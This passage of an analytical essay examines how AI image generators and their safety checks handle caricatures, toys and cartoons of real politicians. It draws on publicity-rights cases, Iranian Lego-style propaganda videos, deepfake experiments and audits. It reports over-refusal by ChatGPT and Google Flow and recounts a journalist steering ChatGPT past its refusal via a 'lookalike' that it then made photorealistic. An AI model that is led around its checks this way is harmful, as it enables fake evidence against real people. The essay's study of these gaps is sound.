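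Judge Alex Kozinski took this objection further in his 1993 dissent, when the full Ninth Circuit refused to rehear *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc.* He wrote that nobody would think of White without the game board, but that with it even a monkey in a wig and gown would evoke her. He warned that the decision gave celebrities control over anything that brought them to mind and would deprive the public of parodies. A jury later awarded White $400,000.

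In his dissent in White v. Samsung, Judge Alex Kozinski argued that even a monkey in a wig and gown would evoke Vanna White if it stood beside the Wheel of Fortune game board. A toy figure can likewise be recognisable because of its surroundings. If viewers recognise a toy prime minister only because of the official residence behind him, software that crops the picture to the face will miss him. However, a rule covering every such picture might also stop a user from making a toy of an invented prime minister outside the same building.

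The robots in the second dispute stood in airport bars modelled on the television comedy *Cheers*. Host International had bought a licence from Paramount, the show's owner, and installed two animatronic figures based on the regular customers Norm and Cliff. George Wendt and John Ratzenberger, the only actors who had played those characters, refused permission and sued. Host renamed the robots Hank and Bob, which Kozinski later called a half-hearted attempt to avoid a lawsuit.

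The trial judge compared photographs of the robots with photographs of the actors and dismissed the case. The Ninth Circuit reversed in *Wendt v. Host International, Inc.* (1995), an unpublished ruling that set no precedent, and told the trial court to compare the actors with the robots themselves. For the claim under the statute, the trial court had to ignore the familiar clothing and the bar, since *White* had separated a likeness from its context. Both could still matter to the broader claim about identity.

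The trial judge then inspected the robots in person and again found no resemblance, except that one robot, like one of the actors, was heavier than the other. He called their facial features "totally different". In 1997 the appeals judges looked at the same robots and concluded that a jury could reasonably disagree with him.

According to *"It's a Little Known Fact" That Copyright Law Is in Conflict* (O'Connor, 2010), the actors also had evidence that strangers had approached them to remark on the resemblance, and they offered surveys about whether customers were confused. The trial judge excluded the surveys, but the appeals court ruled that he should have admitted them.

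This evidence is probably a better guide to recognisability than a judge's inspection. Experienced judges examined the same two robots and disagreed about whether they resembled the actors, while people at the bars apparently made the connection unprompted. But O'Connor pointed out that the strangers' remarks did not establish whether they had recognised the actors or the characters. She also criticised the appeals court for paying almost no attention to the *Cheers* setting when it considered the actors' identities, which probably weakened their case.

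Kozinski thought nobody could separate an actor from a role in this way. His dissent from another Ninth Circuit refusal to rehear a case, *Wendt v. Host International, Inc.* (1999), began "Robots again." He argued that for millions of viewers Wendt and Ratzenberger were Norm and Cliff, so Paramount could not use its own characters without reminding people of the actors. He imagined a studio recasting the fat postman in the comedy *Seinfeld* and being sued by the original actor because the new one reminded people of him.

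The Supreme Court declined to review the dispute, leaving the actors free to continue their lawsuit, according to ABC News' *Norm and Cliff Fight 'Cheers' Robots*. These rulings decided only that a jury could consider whether the *Cheers* robots had violated anyone's rights.

A user who asks an image generator for a toy version of a film character may get an image of a toy that looks like the actor who played the role, even though the request names only the character. A blocklist of celebrities' names would miss this request.

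### What an automated check can recognise

A provider that wants to protect public figures in every style needs software that can identify people. Software that detects realistic people is easier to test, because testers can usually agree on whether a picture looks like a photograph, but it doesn't identify who is shown.

One example is the photorealistic-person classifier that OpenAI built in 2025 to check uploads, mainly to protect children. OpenAI developed it from software it already used to detect minors in Sora. None of its three labels depends on who the person is. A president and a passer-by both count as photorealistic adults, and a caricature of either belongs under "No photorealistic person".

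The classifier detected nearly all the photorealistic people in OpenAI's test, but it was less reliable at judging age. It correctly labelled 97% of the children but only 77.6% of the adults. Since it missed so few people altogether, it must have labelled most of the other adults as children. OpenAI had tuned it to choose "child" in doubtful cases, which makes sense for child protection.

OpenAI's figures also allow a rough estimate of how the classifier handled images that were not photorealistic. About a tenth of the images it flagged, or roughly 210, were false alarms. The test contained a little under 2,000 non-photorealistic images, so the classifier must have passed about nine in ten of them. Passing a drawing of the senator is the correct result for this classifier, so if a provider used it to protect politicians, improving its accuracy would let more caricatures through.

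This classifier could not, by itself, enforce OpenAI's former rule against photorealistic images of underage public figures. To apply that rule to a finished picture of a 15-year-old pop star, software must judge that the picture looks real, that the person is a child and that she is famous. The classifier's labels cover realism and age but not fame, which has to be established another way, such as from her name in the prompt.

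Face-recognition software typically identifies a person by converting their face into a list of numbers and checking whether it is close enough to a list made from a photograph of someone known. A toy-brick figure's face has little to distinguish it, because thousands of others have the same dots and printed smile. The hair and clothes that might identify the figure often lie outside the area the software measures.

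Under Brennan's formula, a 50% caricature moves every point of a man's portrait outwards by half its difference from the average face, and a 50% anticaricature moves it inwards by half. The two are therefore equally far from the accurate portrait, but people took almost four times as long to name the anticaricatures as the caricatures. A program that relied only on distance from the accurate portrait would treat the two as equally good matches. If it accepted only very close matches, it would reject both, including the caricature that people recognise quickly.

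Measuring direction as well as distance could help. Subtracting the average face from a caricature made with the formula leaves (1 + k)(x − n), so the caricature differs from the average in the same direction as the real face, only further. Software that compared directions should in principle recognise one of Brennan's caricatures easily. It would have more trouble with a drawing by an artist who enlarges the nose, shrinks the eyes and leaves out the ears, because those choices also change the direction.

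A model that can reason about the whole picture, like the one OpenAI uses to check finished images, might do better than a face matcher because it can use more than the face. In the bribe cartoon, it could consider the red coat, the glasses, the Senate chamber and any name on the envelope, much as the judges in *White* combined the wig, gown and game board. It could then consider what the senator is doing and whether any rule forbids it.

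Judging style, identity and conduct separately would also suit rules that treat them differently. OpenAI generally allowed violence in artistic or fictional scenes but tried to prevent photorealistic graphic violence in some contexts. Under such a policy, a monitor that checks only whether an image is realistic might apply the right violence rule to a cartoon but miss that the victim is a living politician.

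It is uncertain how well these monitors recognise stylised figures. OpenAI broke down its 2025 test results by subject, such as erotic or violent content, and not by visual style. Some limits are inherent in the task. A monitor cannot recognise a local mayor it has no information about, or check a caption the user has not yet written. It could also make the mistake Judge Alarcon feared and identify any blond woman on a game-show set as Vanna White.

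### False matches with invented characters

Users of Flow, Google's AI video tool, complain of a similar mistake. In *Critical Bug*, a thread on Google's forum for AI developers, a paying subscriber reported that Flow kept rejecting "completely original" characters, with an error message saying that the prompt "might violate our policies about generating prominent people". The subscriber had renamed the characters, rewritten their descriptions and cut the prompts to the essentials, but Flow still blocked almost every attempt that involved a human character.

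Others in the thread had similar trouble with characters that Flow had previously accepted. One had made more than 100 videos with the same character before the errors began. Another said that Flow started treating a character as a prominent person less than 24 hours after they created it. Several could no longer make videos of themselves, including one who said Flow had treated them as a prominent person, though their avatar still worked in Google's Gemini app.

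These complaints cannot show how often the error occurs or what causes it, partly because frustrated customers had good reason to post and satisfied ones did not. The first subscriber blamed an overly sensitive face-matching threshold, but that was a guess. Another suspected that Google's image model tended to produce faces resembling famous people, in which case the filter could be detecting a real resemblance that the user never requested. One person objected that Flow would not make videos of historical figures, but the filter may have been working as Google intended.

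Face matching would, however, produce errors like these if a provider compared each character with a long list of famous people. Suppose the list has 10,000 names and the software wrongly matches an invented face with any one of them only once in 100,000 comparisons. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000

or about 9.5%. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how a tiny error rate grows with the length of the list. Video adds to the problem, because a character appears from many angles and in different lighting, and each new shot is another chance for a false match.

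By the same arithmetic, accepting looser matches to catch caricatures would produce many more false matches. If the provider relaxed the threshold to allow one false match in 10,000 comparisons, the chance of an invented character being matched to somebody on the list would rise to about 63%. A shorter list would reduce the errors but leave more public figures unprotected. A provider could also require a second cue, such as a name in the prompt or a familiar setting, before blocking a doubtful match. That would let most invented characters through, but it would miss a caricature recognisable only by its face.

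One user in *Critical Bug* complained specifically about sequences with "realistic characters". If Flow's filter covers only photorealistic images, as Google Cloud's does, switching to a cartoon style could help a film-maker avoid false matches for an invented heroine, but it could also let another user get a real senator past the filter.

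## Harms that do not depend on passing for a photograph

A filter that lets through a cartoon of a real senator has failed only if the cartoon can do harm. The argument for leaving cartoons alone has three premises:

1. A stylised image deceives nobody about what a camera saw.
2. Deception is the main harm of a fake likeness.
3. An image that cannot do the main harm needs no special limit.

If all three are true, Google Cloud is right to aim its "Celebrity" filter only at photorealistic pictures. The argument also gives providers a test that software can apply and keeps them from interfering with political cartoons.

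A series of videos from the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel showed Donald Trump and other public figures as toy-brick characters, so nobody could have mistaken the videos for camera footage.

### The Explosive Media videos

Explosive Media, an outlet in Tehran, began posting in June 2025, according to *Explosive Media*, an analysis by the Canadian government unit RRM Canada. Its first videos, one-minute commentaries in Farsi with human presenters, drew few viewers. On March 7, 2026, a week after the war began, the group switched to English and to AI animation in the style of *The Lego Movie*. By April 10 it had released more than a dozen such videos, according to Ars Technica's *Pro-Iran Explosive Media trolls Trump with AI-generated Lego cartoons* (2026).

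Trump is usually the villain. He has an oversized yellow head and behaves like a lonely old man prone to tantrums. In one video he throws a chair at his generals while Iranian officers press a red button labelled "Back to the Stone Age". New Lines' *Slopaganda Comes of Age* describes another in which he sinks into a pile of files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and a gravestone carries Trump's name and the dates 1946–2026. Most of the videos have a rap soundtrack that insults him.

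Explosive Media presents itself as independent and asks its audience for cryptocurrency donations. RRM Canada concluded that the group was probably linked to Saeed Jalili, who represents Iran's Supreme Leader on the country's national security council. One of the group's presenters seems to have worked on Jalili's 2024 presidential campaign and later appeared on Jalili's Telegram account, telling subscribers to follow him at Explosive Media. This evidence is circumstantial and depends partly on a physical resemblance. But a spokesman who called himself Mr Explosive, after first denying that he worked for the government, admitted to the BBC that the government was a "customer". He also said that his team had fewer than ten people and used Lego-style graphics "because it is a world language".

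RRM Canada estimated that at least 83 million users watched the videos in March 2026, and thought the true figure was probably about 200 million because platforms had often removed them. It used the 83 million figure for both users and views, so it is unclear how many separate people watched. Russian and Iranian state media promoted the first video within 12 hours, but accounts in those countries produced only about 4 million of the views. RRM Canada also cited an Atlantic Council research lab, which said the videos' humour attracted people who would otherwise have ignored material about the war. If that is right, the cartoon style increased the audience.

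Nobody outside the group seems to know which tools it used to make the videos (404 Media, 2026). It may have used a commercial generator that allows toy versions of presidents, one whose checks failed to catch the videos, or a model without safeguards. The videos are therefore not evidence that anyone bypassed a safeguard.

YouTube suspended the group's channel on March 27. The group complained that YouTube had removed it for "violent content" and asked whether Lego-style animations could really be violent, according to Combs (2026), in *Iran-linked AI Lego video account removed by YouTube*. YouTube told the news agency AFP that the channel had broken its "spam, deceptive practices and scams policies", but did not elaborate, according to Arab News' *YouTube terminates pro-Iran channel posting Lego-style clips mocking Trump* (2026). Neither the group nor YouTube mentioned Trump's likeness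 in explaining the removal. Instagram reportedly took down one of the group's accounts while another stayed up, and other people kept sharing the videos on YouTube.

The Lego Group, which had no part in the videos, did not publicly object to them. Combs reported in *Toy company treads gingerly on Lego-style pro-Iran videos* that a firm representing the company answered repeated enquiries with "There's no comment from the Lego Group". In 2020, the company did tell reporters that it was not involved in a Chinese state-media animation that used similar bricks to mock the American response to Covid-19. Two analysts at a Washington think tank guessed that it stayed silent this time because it feared offending customers or attracting Iranian hackers.

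### False beliefs without a fake photograph

A cartoon that no one mistakes for a photograph can still give viewers false beliefs about events. In April 2026 Explosive Media released a video in which toy-brick Iranian soldiers capture an American airman after Iran has shot down his jet. US officials said special forces had rescued the airman on April 4. When the BBC put this to Mr Explosive, he replied that there had possibly been no lost pilot and that the Americans had come to steal uranium.

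An American influencer then told her TikTok viewers that the Lego videos had been "shockingly accurate so far" and had broken the story of a secret uranium mission. She was treating the animators as a news source, though she obviously knew the videos were animated. Other videos showed Iranian missiles destroying identifiable power stations and airports in the Gulf, most of which had suffered only limited damage.

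People get many of their beliefs from sources they trust, without asking for photographs, and an entertaining cartoon can win a large audience for an unreliable source. Defenders of such cartoons could fairly object that the animation hardly mattered here, since the uranium story could have spread just as well in a sentence of text. A drawing also gives viewers less reason to believe a claim than a photograph does, because it is not evidence that anything happened. The example of one influencer does not show how many people believed the story.

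Viewers can also be mistaken about who made a video. Someone who donates to a seemingly independent studio has been misled if the studio works for a government, and the toy-brick style of its videos does not reveal that connection.

### Persuasion by images that people know are unreal

The second premise, that deception is the main harm, fits poorly with what makers of political images say about their work. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the two countries' 2024 elections, including fact-checkers, journalists and officials and, in India, political consultants and influencers. The researchers sorted AI depictions of candidates by whether the use of AI was hidden or obvious and whether the depiction was flattering or hostile. They reserved "deepfake" for hidden, hostile depictions, which were a small part of the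 total. They called obvious, hostile ones "deep roasts", a category that would include Explosive Media's videos of Trump.

Many of the Indian creators wanted to persuade people and did not need to deceive them. Describing one image of a candidate, the consultant Ritwick Shrivastav said his team "purposefully made it more cartoony" so that viewers would know it was unreal. He said people who understood the message "do not care whether the image is real". Making the use of AI obvious also lowered the risk of a defamation claim or a damaged reputation. A safeguard that covers only photorealistic pictures gives such a consultant another reason to choose a cartoon.

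These interviews are good evidence of what creators intend, but they do not establish that the images work. A consultant has an interest in believing that the images work, and Shrivastav was describing a picture meant to flatter a politician.

Trump once posted an AI video of himself in a fighter jet, dumping excrement on protesters. New Lines magazine argues that his supporters knew he had not flown the jet, but that the video expressed an "emotional truth" about the kind of president they thought he was. The magazine attributes this effect to the realism of AI video, but it also says that the Iranian videos, which look like toys, have the same effect. If so, realism can hardly be the cause.

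Persuasion is not a harm in itself. If a voter laughs at a toy-brick Trump and decides that the war is a mistake, the picture has served the ordinary purpose of a political cartoon. The second premise is in doubt only if people draw false or unfair conclusions from a picture they know is not real.

The first experiment in Clark and Lewandowsky's *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026) resembled the bribe cartoon, except that the video was realistic and the official was fictional. Of 175 participants in the United States, 75 read a warning that the video was a deepfake, then watched a local official admit in a bar that he took a bribe. The other 100 watched a version in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the confession. Everyone then rated the man's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

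The people who had read the warning gave an average of 0.87, compared with −0.40 for those who had not heard the confession. The difference was 0.96 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. Some participants may not have believed the warning, so the researchers looked separately at the 52 who agreed that the video was fake and found that their average was also 0.87.

A second experiment, with 275 people, found a smaller effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The deepfake raised the average guilt rating 2.43 points above the comparison group's without a warning, and 0.91 points above it with a specific warning. In a third experiment, 223 people in Britain watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Of the 50 who saw a deepfake with a warning, 28 still relied on the video to conclude that she had eaten meat.

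Warning viewers about a deepfake and discrediting its speaker does not seem to eliminate the video's influence. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports an experiment in which a deepfake showed a witness making an accusation. A warning combined with a voiceover that undermined the witness's credibility reduced the video's effect on perceived guilt by only about half.

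These results may not apply to a cartoon of a real senator. The videos looked real, and people may rely on a lifelike confession when they would not rely on a drawn one. The participants also knew nothing else about the official, whereas voters already have opinions about their senator and other sources of information. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that showing a fictional video inside a fictional story may have confused people about what counted as evidence. A participant could reasonably have taken the confession as part of the plot.

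Effects measured in surveys can also be smaller in ordinary life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers instructed chatbots to argue covertly against users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Users' attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations after eight weeks, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation in a survey. The two conditions differed in both openness and setting, so the gap cannot be attributed to either one alone. But the survey conversation did persuade people, even though the chatbot was open about its aim.

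None of these experiments used a cartoon, a toy or a caricature. Clark and Lewandowsky note that most earlier studies of deepfake warnings used a satirical video that was already public, and that none had a proper comparison group. There is therefore no direct evidence on whether AI cartoons change opinions of real politicians. Researchers could test this by showing some people a toy-brick video of a senator taking a bribe, others a realistic version and others nothing, then asking them all weeks later what they think of her.

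View counts do not measure how much the videos influenced people. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, estimated that Iran's wider AI campaign, which also borrowed the look of Pixar films and Minecraft, drew more than a billion views in the first month of the war. But McNeil (2026), in *AI-savvy pro-Iran groups troll America with Lego Movie-style propaganda videos*, reported that the videos' influence was unclear. The war was already unpopular in the United States, so many viewers may have shared the videos because they already agreed with them.

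### Satire and propaganda in the same style

Americans made toy-brick videos of the same people. The Daily Beast's *How AI Satirist Turns MAGA Goons Into Lego Laughing Stocks* profiled Drew Ponder, who planned to release at least one a day. His "Strait Outta Iran" shows a brick Trump with a giant dancing chicken and a shower of tacos, which refer to the taunt "Trump always chickens out" (TACO). Explosive Media also ended a video with Trump crying as he eats a taco. Ponder set pictures depicting Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, as drunk to a sea shanty, and made a song about Kash Patel, the FBI director.

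Unlike the Iranian group, Ponder named his tools. He said he used Grok, ChatGPT and Suno, an AI music generator, for the lyrics, audio and video clips, then edited everything by hand. He said a video took him an hour or two. He did not say which tool he used to depict the officials or whether any had refused a request, so his account does not show that he bypassed a safeguard either.

Politicians were using AI against one another by 2025. *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025) described one week that autumn. Andrew Cuomo, then running for mayor of New York, released an advertisement in which an AI version of him drives a subway train and washes skyscraper windows. Trump mocked Democratic leaders in a video that critics called racist, and California governor Gavin Newsom replied with videos of a "cartoonishly oafish" Vice President JD Vance.

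CJR said Newsom was contradicting the spirit of a law he had signed a year earlier against deceptive AI content in elections. That seems a little unfair if nobody could mistake the oafish Vance for the real one. Anika Collier Navaroli, a Columbia journalism professor, worried more broadly that such videos make a dangerous technology seem normal. This is plausible, but people who see many obvious fakes might also become quicker to suspect less obvious ones.

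Satire and propaganda are hard to tell apart from the pictures alone. Ponder and Explosive Media used the same style and the same joke about the same president, and both wanted to change minds. Accuracy is not a reliable test either, because satirists exaggerate and can be unfair. One of Ponder's videos portrays Erika Kirk, the widow of the activist Charlie Kirk, as a cold-hearted opportunist. Government involvement is not enough to distinguish them, since the White House posts AI videos too.

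The clearest difference is that Explosive Media concealed who its customer was. Ponder works under his own name, and viewers know whose side Newsom and the White House are on. Some analysts also stress purpose. One told RTÉ that Iran was fighting "a global war" of propaganda, in contrast to messaging that resembles a domestic political campaign. An image generator cannot detect the customer or the purpose from a request for a toy-brick president eating a taco. A platform that can trace how accounts behave and who runs them is better placed to act on hidden sponsorship, and can do so without banning such jokes.

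### Which harms a cartoon style weakens

The third premise extends a claim about the main harm to all harms. Even if deception is the worst harm a fake likeness can do, a cartoon may do others serious enough to need a limit. The cartoon style reduces some of these more than others.

**False factual claims.** A cartoon looks less like proof than a photograph does, but it can still convey a false claim, such as that the senator in the bribe cartoon takes bribes. The effect depends largely on whether viewers read the cartoon as a statement of fact or as a comment on something they already know. Many viewers who know that she has just voted for a donor's favourite bill will take the envelope as a metaphor, but those who have never heard of her may assume that the cartoonist is referring to a real scandal.

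**Sexual humiliation.** Some toy-brick videos ridicule Trump sexually. Al Bawaba's *Trump is BJ queen, wears baby diaper* (2026) reported on one that spread in July. A visibly artificial picture removes one part of the injury, because nobody will think they have seen the person's real body. The picture is still degrading, and strangers can still send it to its subject. A plastic figure with a blank torso can show much less than a detailed drawing, which can be as explicit as any photograph. None of the experiments above measured distress, so how much a cartoon style reduces it is a matter of judgement.

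A cartoon can dehumanise someone more than a photograph can, because an artist can turn a person into a demon, a puppet or an insect. Explosive Media showed Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drinking blood, an image that recalls the old libel that Jews murder children for their blood. Mr Explosive told the BBC that the videos were "anti-Zionist", not antisemitic, and that the blood represented atrocities. The Greek newspaper To Vima reported that Iran's embassy in the Netherlands had shared a clip in which Netanyahu is a boy from *Toy Story* playing with a Trump doll, and called the clip a modern version of an antisemitic trope.

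Such images harm people who do not appear in them. *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces* (2025), a study of AI images on the politics board of the forum 4chan, includes a fake Pixar poster that uses an elderly man in Jewish religious dress to mock Jewish families. According to 404 Media, the US Department of Homeland Security did something similar in October 2025, when it used the video game *Halo* to compare immigrants to a horde of mindless monsters.

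Cartoonists can fairly reply that they have always drawn politicians as monsters. An American poster from the Second World War showed an X-ray of Hitler's head full of skeletons and snakes, and 404 Media compared it with an Iranian cartoon of Trump's mind. It helps to distinguish images that attack someone for what they have done from those that attack them for the group they belong to. This can be hard to judge, and the makers of the depiction of Netanyahu drinking blood and their critics disagree about which kind it is.

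**Threats and incitement.** After the US senator Lindsey Graham died in July 2026, Explosive Media released a video in which a cloaked figure frightens a toy-brick Graham into a fatal heart attack. A medic ticks "Lindsey" off a list, and the next name is "Laura". The group captioned the video "Who's next?" The right-wing activist Laura Loomer took it as a death threat, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran regime-backed Lego propaganda threatens Laura Loomer*. The group said that X had removed the video after 1.9 million views and locked the group's account. The group then made toy figures of other pro-Israel commentators.

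The toy style barely weakens this threat, which depends on the list, the caption and the group's connection to a government that might act on it. A playful style may even give the person making a threat an excuse. The 4chan study describes a man who threatened a Florida sheriff, Mike Chitwood, and added "in Minecraft" to suggest that the threat was harmless. Someone then generated a cartoon of a frightened Chitwood with a Minecraft character behind him, implying that the man should not be arrested. However, a ban on all cartoons of a politician's death would also prohibit a good deal of ordinary black humour. A viewer cannot tell from the picture alone whether the gravestone with Trump's dates is a threat or a joke.

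**False endorsement.** Style hardly matters here, because people do not expect an endorsement to look like a photograph. The boxed figure of a singer and Samsung's robot are examples. Flattering pictures are the most likely to mislead. Daepp and colleagues found that some Indian candidates had authorised AI portrayals of themselves while influencers made admiring ones on their own initiative, so a voter could not easily tell which ones the candidate had approved. Nobody would think that Trump had approved the Explosive Media videos, but some viewers might wonder whether the Lego Group had.

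A supporter of the third premise can accept everything on this list and still say that cartoons need no special limit, because a provider could apply its general rules to them. OpenAI's policy already forbids threats, harassment and defamation in any style, and SpaceXSI's forbids pornographic likenesses. These rules are a good reason not to write a separate one against caricature, but a provider often has to know who a cartoon depicts before it can apply them. A violence filter applied to the Graham video would detect a plastic man having a heart attack and a medic with a checklist. Detecting the threat would require recognising Graham, knowing that he had just died and working out who "Laura" was. A provider that checks identity only in photorealistic pictures would miss the threat.

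## What tests of image generators have found

A rule against threatening cartoons of real people works only if the checks can recognise the person in the cartoon. Journalists, academics and OpenAI have tested how image generators handle public figures, but nearly all requested realistic pictures or left the style open. No published test seems to have used matched prompts, which are requests for the same person in the same scene that differ only in visual style. The evidence on toys and caricatures therefore comes from a few informal experiments and tests designed for other purposes.

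### Tests that involved more than one style

The closest thing to a test of cartoons of politicians came from a journalist at GZERO Media, about a week after OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator in March 2025. *What we learned from a week of AI-generated cartoons* reports that ChatGPT redrew the journalist in the style of Studio Ghibli, a Japanese animation company, but refused to make a cartoon of Donald Trump. It replied that it couldn't create images of real people, "including public figures", and offered a "fictional or stylized character inspired by a certain persona" instead.

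The journalist then asked ChatGPT for somebody who resembled Trump without being exactly like him, and it produced Trump with a slightly wider face. After that, it placed this cartoon character in front of the White House, made him hyperrealistic and showed him falling down steps. GZERO Media pointed out that someone could use the last picture to support a false report that the president was injured.

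GZERO Media presented the episode as proof of weak safeguards, but the chat may also include an over-refusal. ChatGPT first refused to draw the cartoon, which OpenAI's March 2025 rule allowed unless Trump had opted out. It later produced the realistic picture of the fall without objection. That picture was the most likely to break a rule, so this may be an enforcement gap.

It is hard to tell how much style affected ChatGPT's responses, because the journalist asked for Trump himself only as a cartoon and for a realistic picture only of the lookalike. ChatGPT might have refused a photograph of Trump just as quickly. Five requests in one chat are also very few, because a generator can respond differently to the same words on another day. But the chat suggests that a cartoon can be a step towards a fake photograph. A provider that relaxes its checks for cartoons needs to check again when the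 user asks for a realistic version.

The Verge tested Nano Banana Pro, an image model that Google released in November 2025. In *Google’s Nano Banana Pro generates excellent conspiracy fuel*, it reported "no resistance whatsoever" to requests for an aeroplane flying into the twin towers and for a man with a rifle hiding in Dealey Plaza, where John F. Kennedy was shot. The model produced cartoon and photorealistic versions of both scenes and linked them to the historical events, although the prompts mentioned neither 9/11 nor Kennedy.

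The generator also produced the realistic versions, so style made no difference here. Neither request names a public figure, so the experiment cannot show whether asking for a cartoon helps users avoid a block on depicting politicians. Google forbids misleading content meant to deceive, so the realistic pictures might mean that it isn't fully enforcing its rules, but a cartoon of a historical event does not obviously break any of them.

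For *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) at Sony needed software that could tell whether a picture contained a recognisable celebrity, fictional character or company logo. To choose it, they generated 45 pictures of each of 201 subjects: 15 cartoons, 15 photorealistic images and 15 with no style specified. They checked by hand whether each picture showed its subject, added thousands of pictures from the web, and tested 14 AI models that can interpret images.

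The model that Hoag and colleagues chose was right 67.7% of the time about whether a picture contained anything recognisable. Answering "no" every time would have scored about 54%. When the model correctly detected a single subject, it also got the name right 89.6% of the time. Hoag and colleagues reported separate scores for generated pictures and pictures from the web, but not for cartoons and photorealistic images. They could presumably use the same data to work out whether cartoon celebrities are harder to recognise, but the answer would apply to their detector, not to the checks that companies use.

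### Audits of public figures in general

Most audits test only whether a system will depict a public figure at all. In a test published by CJR in October 2025, researchers at the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked six image and video generators to show fifteen politicians, technology executives and other well-known people at a protest.

Grok allowed depictions of all fifteen people, and Meta AI allowed everyone except Taylor Swift. ChatGPT allowed about half, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and all the candidates for mayor of New York. Sora made videos only of people who had agreed to this through its cameo feature. Audits like this can go out of date within weeks. Google's Gemini had been among the strictest systems until a new release that month began producing realistic images of Trump, Joe Biden, Elon Musk, Swift and Andrew Cuomo.

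The Tow Center did not vary the style, and its test does not show a gap of either kind. It recorded what each system permitted, not whether the pictures broke a rule, and attending a protest is not obviously harmful. ChatGPT's refusals could have been unnecessary, or the people concerned could have opted out.

A system can also accept a request without producing a likeness. Grok and Meta AI both produced images of Zohran Mamdani, a mayoral candidate, that did not look like him. An auditor who counted only refusals would miss these failures. Caricatures are harder to judge, because the auditor has to decide whether an oversized chin is a poor likeness or a deliberate exaggeration.

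The Columbia Journalism Review reported that Reality Defender, a company that detects AI-made media, used sophisticated methods to create deepfakes on Sora within a day of the app's release, although OpenAI's rules banned videos of real people without their consent.

Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025), in *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, tested Nano Banana Pro for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims. They wrote a short prompt for each of 30 false claims that had spread in October and November 2025, five on each of six subjects. The model produced an image advancing the claim on the first attempt for all 30 prompts, including the nine that involved public figures. One image shows Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, at an official podium announcing a link between autism and Tylenol used during circumcisions.

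This audit found both a coverage gap and an enforcement gap. According to Chomnalez and Rubinson, Google had no published rule against depicting public figures in Nano Banana Pro, so the model was allowed to depict Kennedy at a podium. If the likeness alone can harm him, that is a coverage gap. But Google's general policy prohibits misleading claims about harmful health practices "in order to deceive", and a fake news report about Tylenol likely violates that policy once someone passes it off as real. In that respect, the gap is in enforcement.

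The model also added a real person whom the prompt had not named. When Chomnalez and Rubinson asked for an MSNBC news broadcast, the picture included Nicolle Wallace, one of the channel's presenters. A blocklist that checks only prompts could not have detected her.

NewsGuard tested claims suited to pictures that look like evidence, such as news broadcasts, passports and graphs, and did not request cartoons. A model that refused no realistic requests would probably also have drawn Kennedy at the podium as a toy-brick figure. By contrast, an earlier NewsGuard audit found that Midjourney blocked every request for Biden or Trump before the 2024 election.

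Hoag and colleagues used their detector in a much larger audit in March 2026. They sent 1,809 prompts to each of 14 image models, including 414 about 46 celebrities such as Swift and Musk. A third of the prompts named the subject and the rest only described it. They counted how often each model refused and how often it produced something their detector recognised.

The three strictest models, two from Amazon and one from Runway, refused nearly every prompt that named a celebrity. Stability AI's three commercial models refused only about 1% of all prompts. When a prompt described a celebrity without naming them, the models produced a recognisable person about 8% of the time on average, compared with about 28% for video-game characters and nearly half for superheroes.

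Hoag and colleagues suggested that some of the celebrity descriptions were too generic. One description of the actor Daniel Craig mentions short dark hair, blue eyes and a strong jaw, which would fit many men. Superheroes are easier to describe because they wear the same costume in every picture. A senator who always wears a red coat and round glasses may, like a superhero, be easier to describe than Craig, so the low figure for celebrities might underestimate how easily a description can produce a recognisable toy of her.

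The audit's prompts did not vary the style systematically, which makes the results for Google's Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 hard to interpret. The two models refused at most about 5% of the celebrity prompts, although Google's documentation describes a "Celebrity" filter for photorealistic pictures. The prompts that named a celebrity asked only for "a depiction", so the filter may have missed photorealistic portraits, or the models may have produced drawings, which the filter does not cover.

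Stability AI's low refusal rate has a similar problem. The company says it turns suspected requests for public figures into cartoons in at least some of its products. If the versions that Hoag and colleagues tested did this, the audit would have counted a cartoon of Swift as a recognisable celebrity, just as it would a fake photograph of her. The researchers did not compare the pictures with the companies' own rules, so their results do not establish a gap in either the rules' coverage or their enforcement.

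Google's Nano Banana, the predecessor of Nano Banana Pro, refused more than a third of the sentences that described a celebrity without naming them. Some checks may therefore identify a person from the description, or react to words such as "actor". The figure is uncertain because Hoag and colleagues had to infer this model's refusals from a nonspecific error code.

### OpenAI's own results

Outside auditors can see only whether a picture appears, but OpenAI can also test images that its checks would have blocked. It did this with deliberately harmful prompts in its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card*, published on April 21, 2026. An automated grader used the consensus of ten judgements to decide which of the resulting pictures broke OpenAI's policy.

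Violating images that got past both the prompt check and the image check made up 0.87% of all images generated in the model's instant mode (27 of 3,112) and 0.84% in thinking mode (58 of 6,944). The checks missed a larger share of the violating images in thinking mode, 12.5% (58 of 464) compared with 3.9% (27 of 685) in instant mode. However, thinking mode produced violating images much less often, because OpenAI had trained it to turn harmful requests into acceptable pictures.

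All of these are enforcement gaps, because the grader counted only images that broke OpenAI's policy. The test could not find coverage gaps, because a demeaning caricature that the policy does not cover would have counted as safe. OpenAI did not break down the results by subject or style, so it is unclear how many of the 85 undetected images, if any, showed politicians drawn as toys.

OpenAI reported safety results by subject when it released Images 2.5 in September 2026. Its "Other" category combined "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" with religious figures, religious satire, attempts to trick the system and requests based on images. In this category, 1.64% of prompts to one version of the model and 1.53% to the other led to an unsafe image that the checks would have let through. The rate for Images 2.0 was 2.08%.

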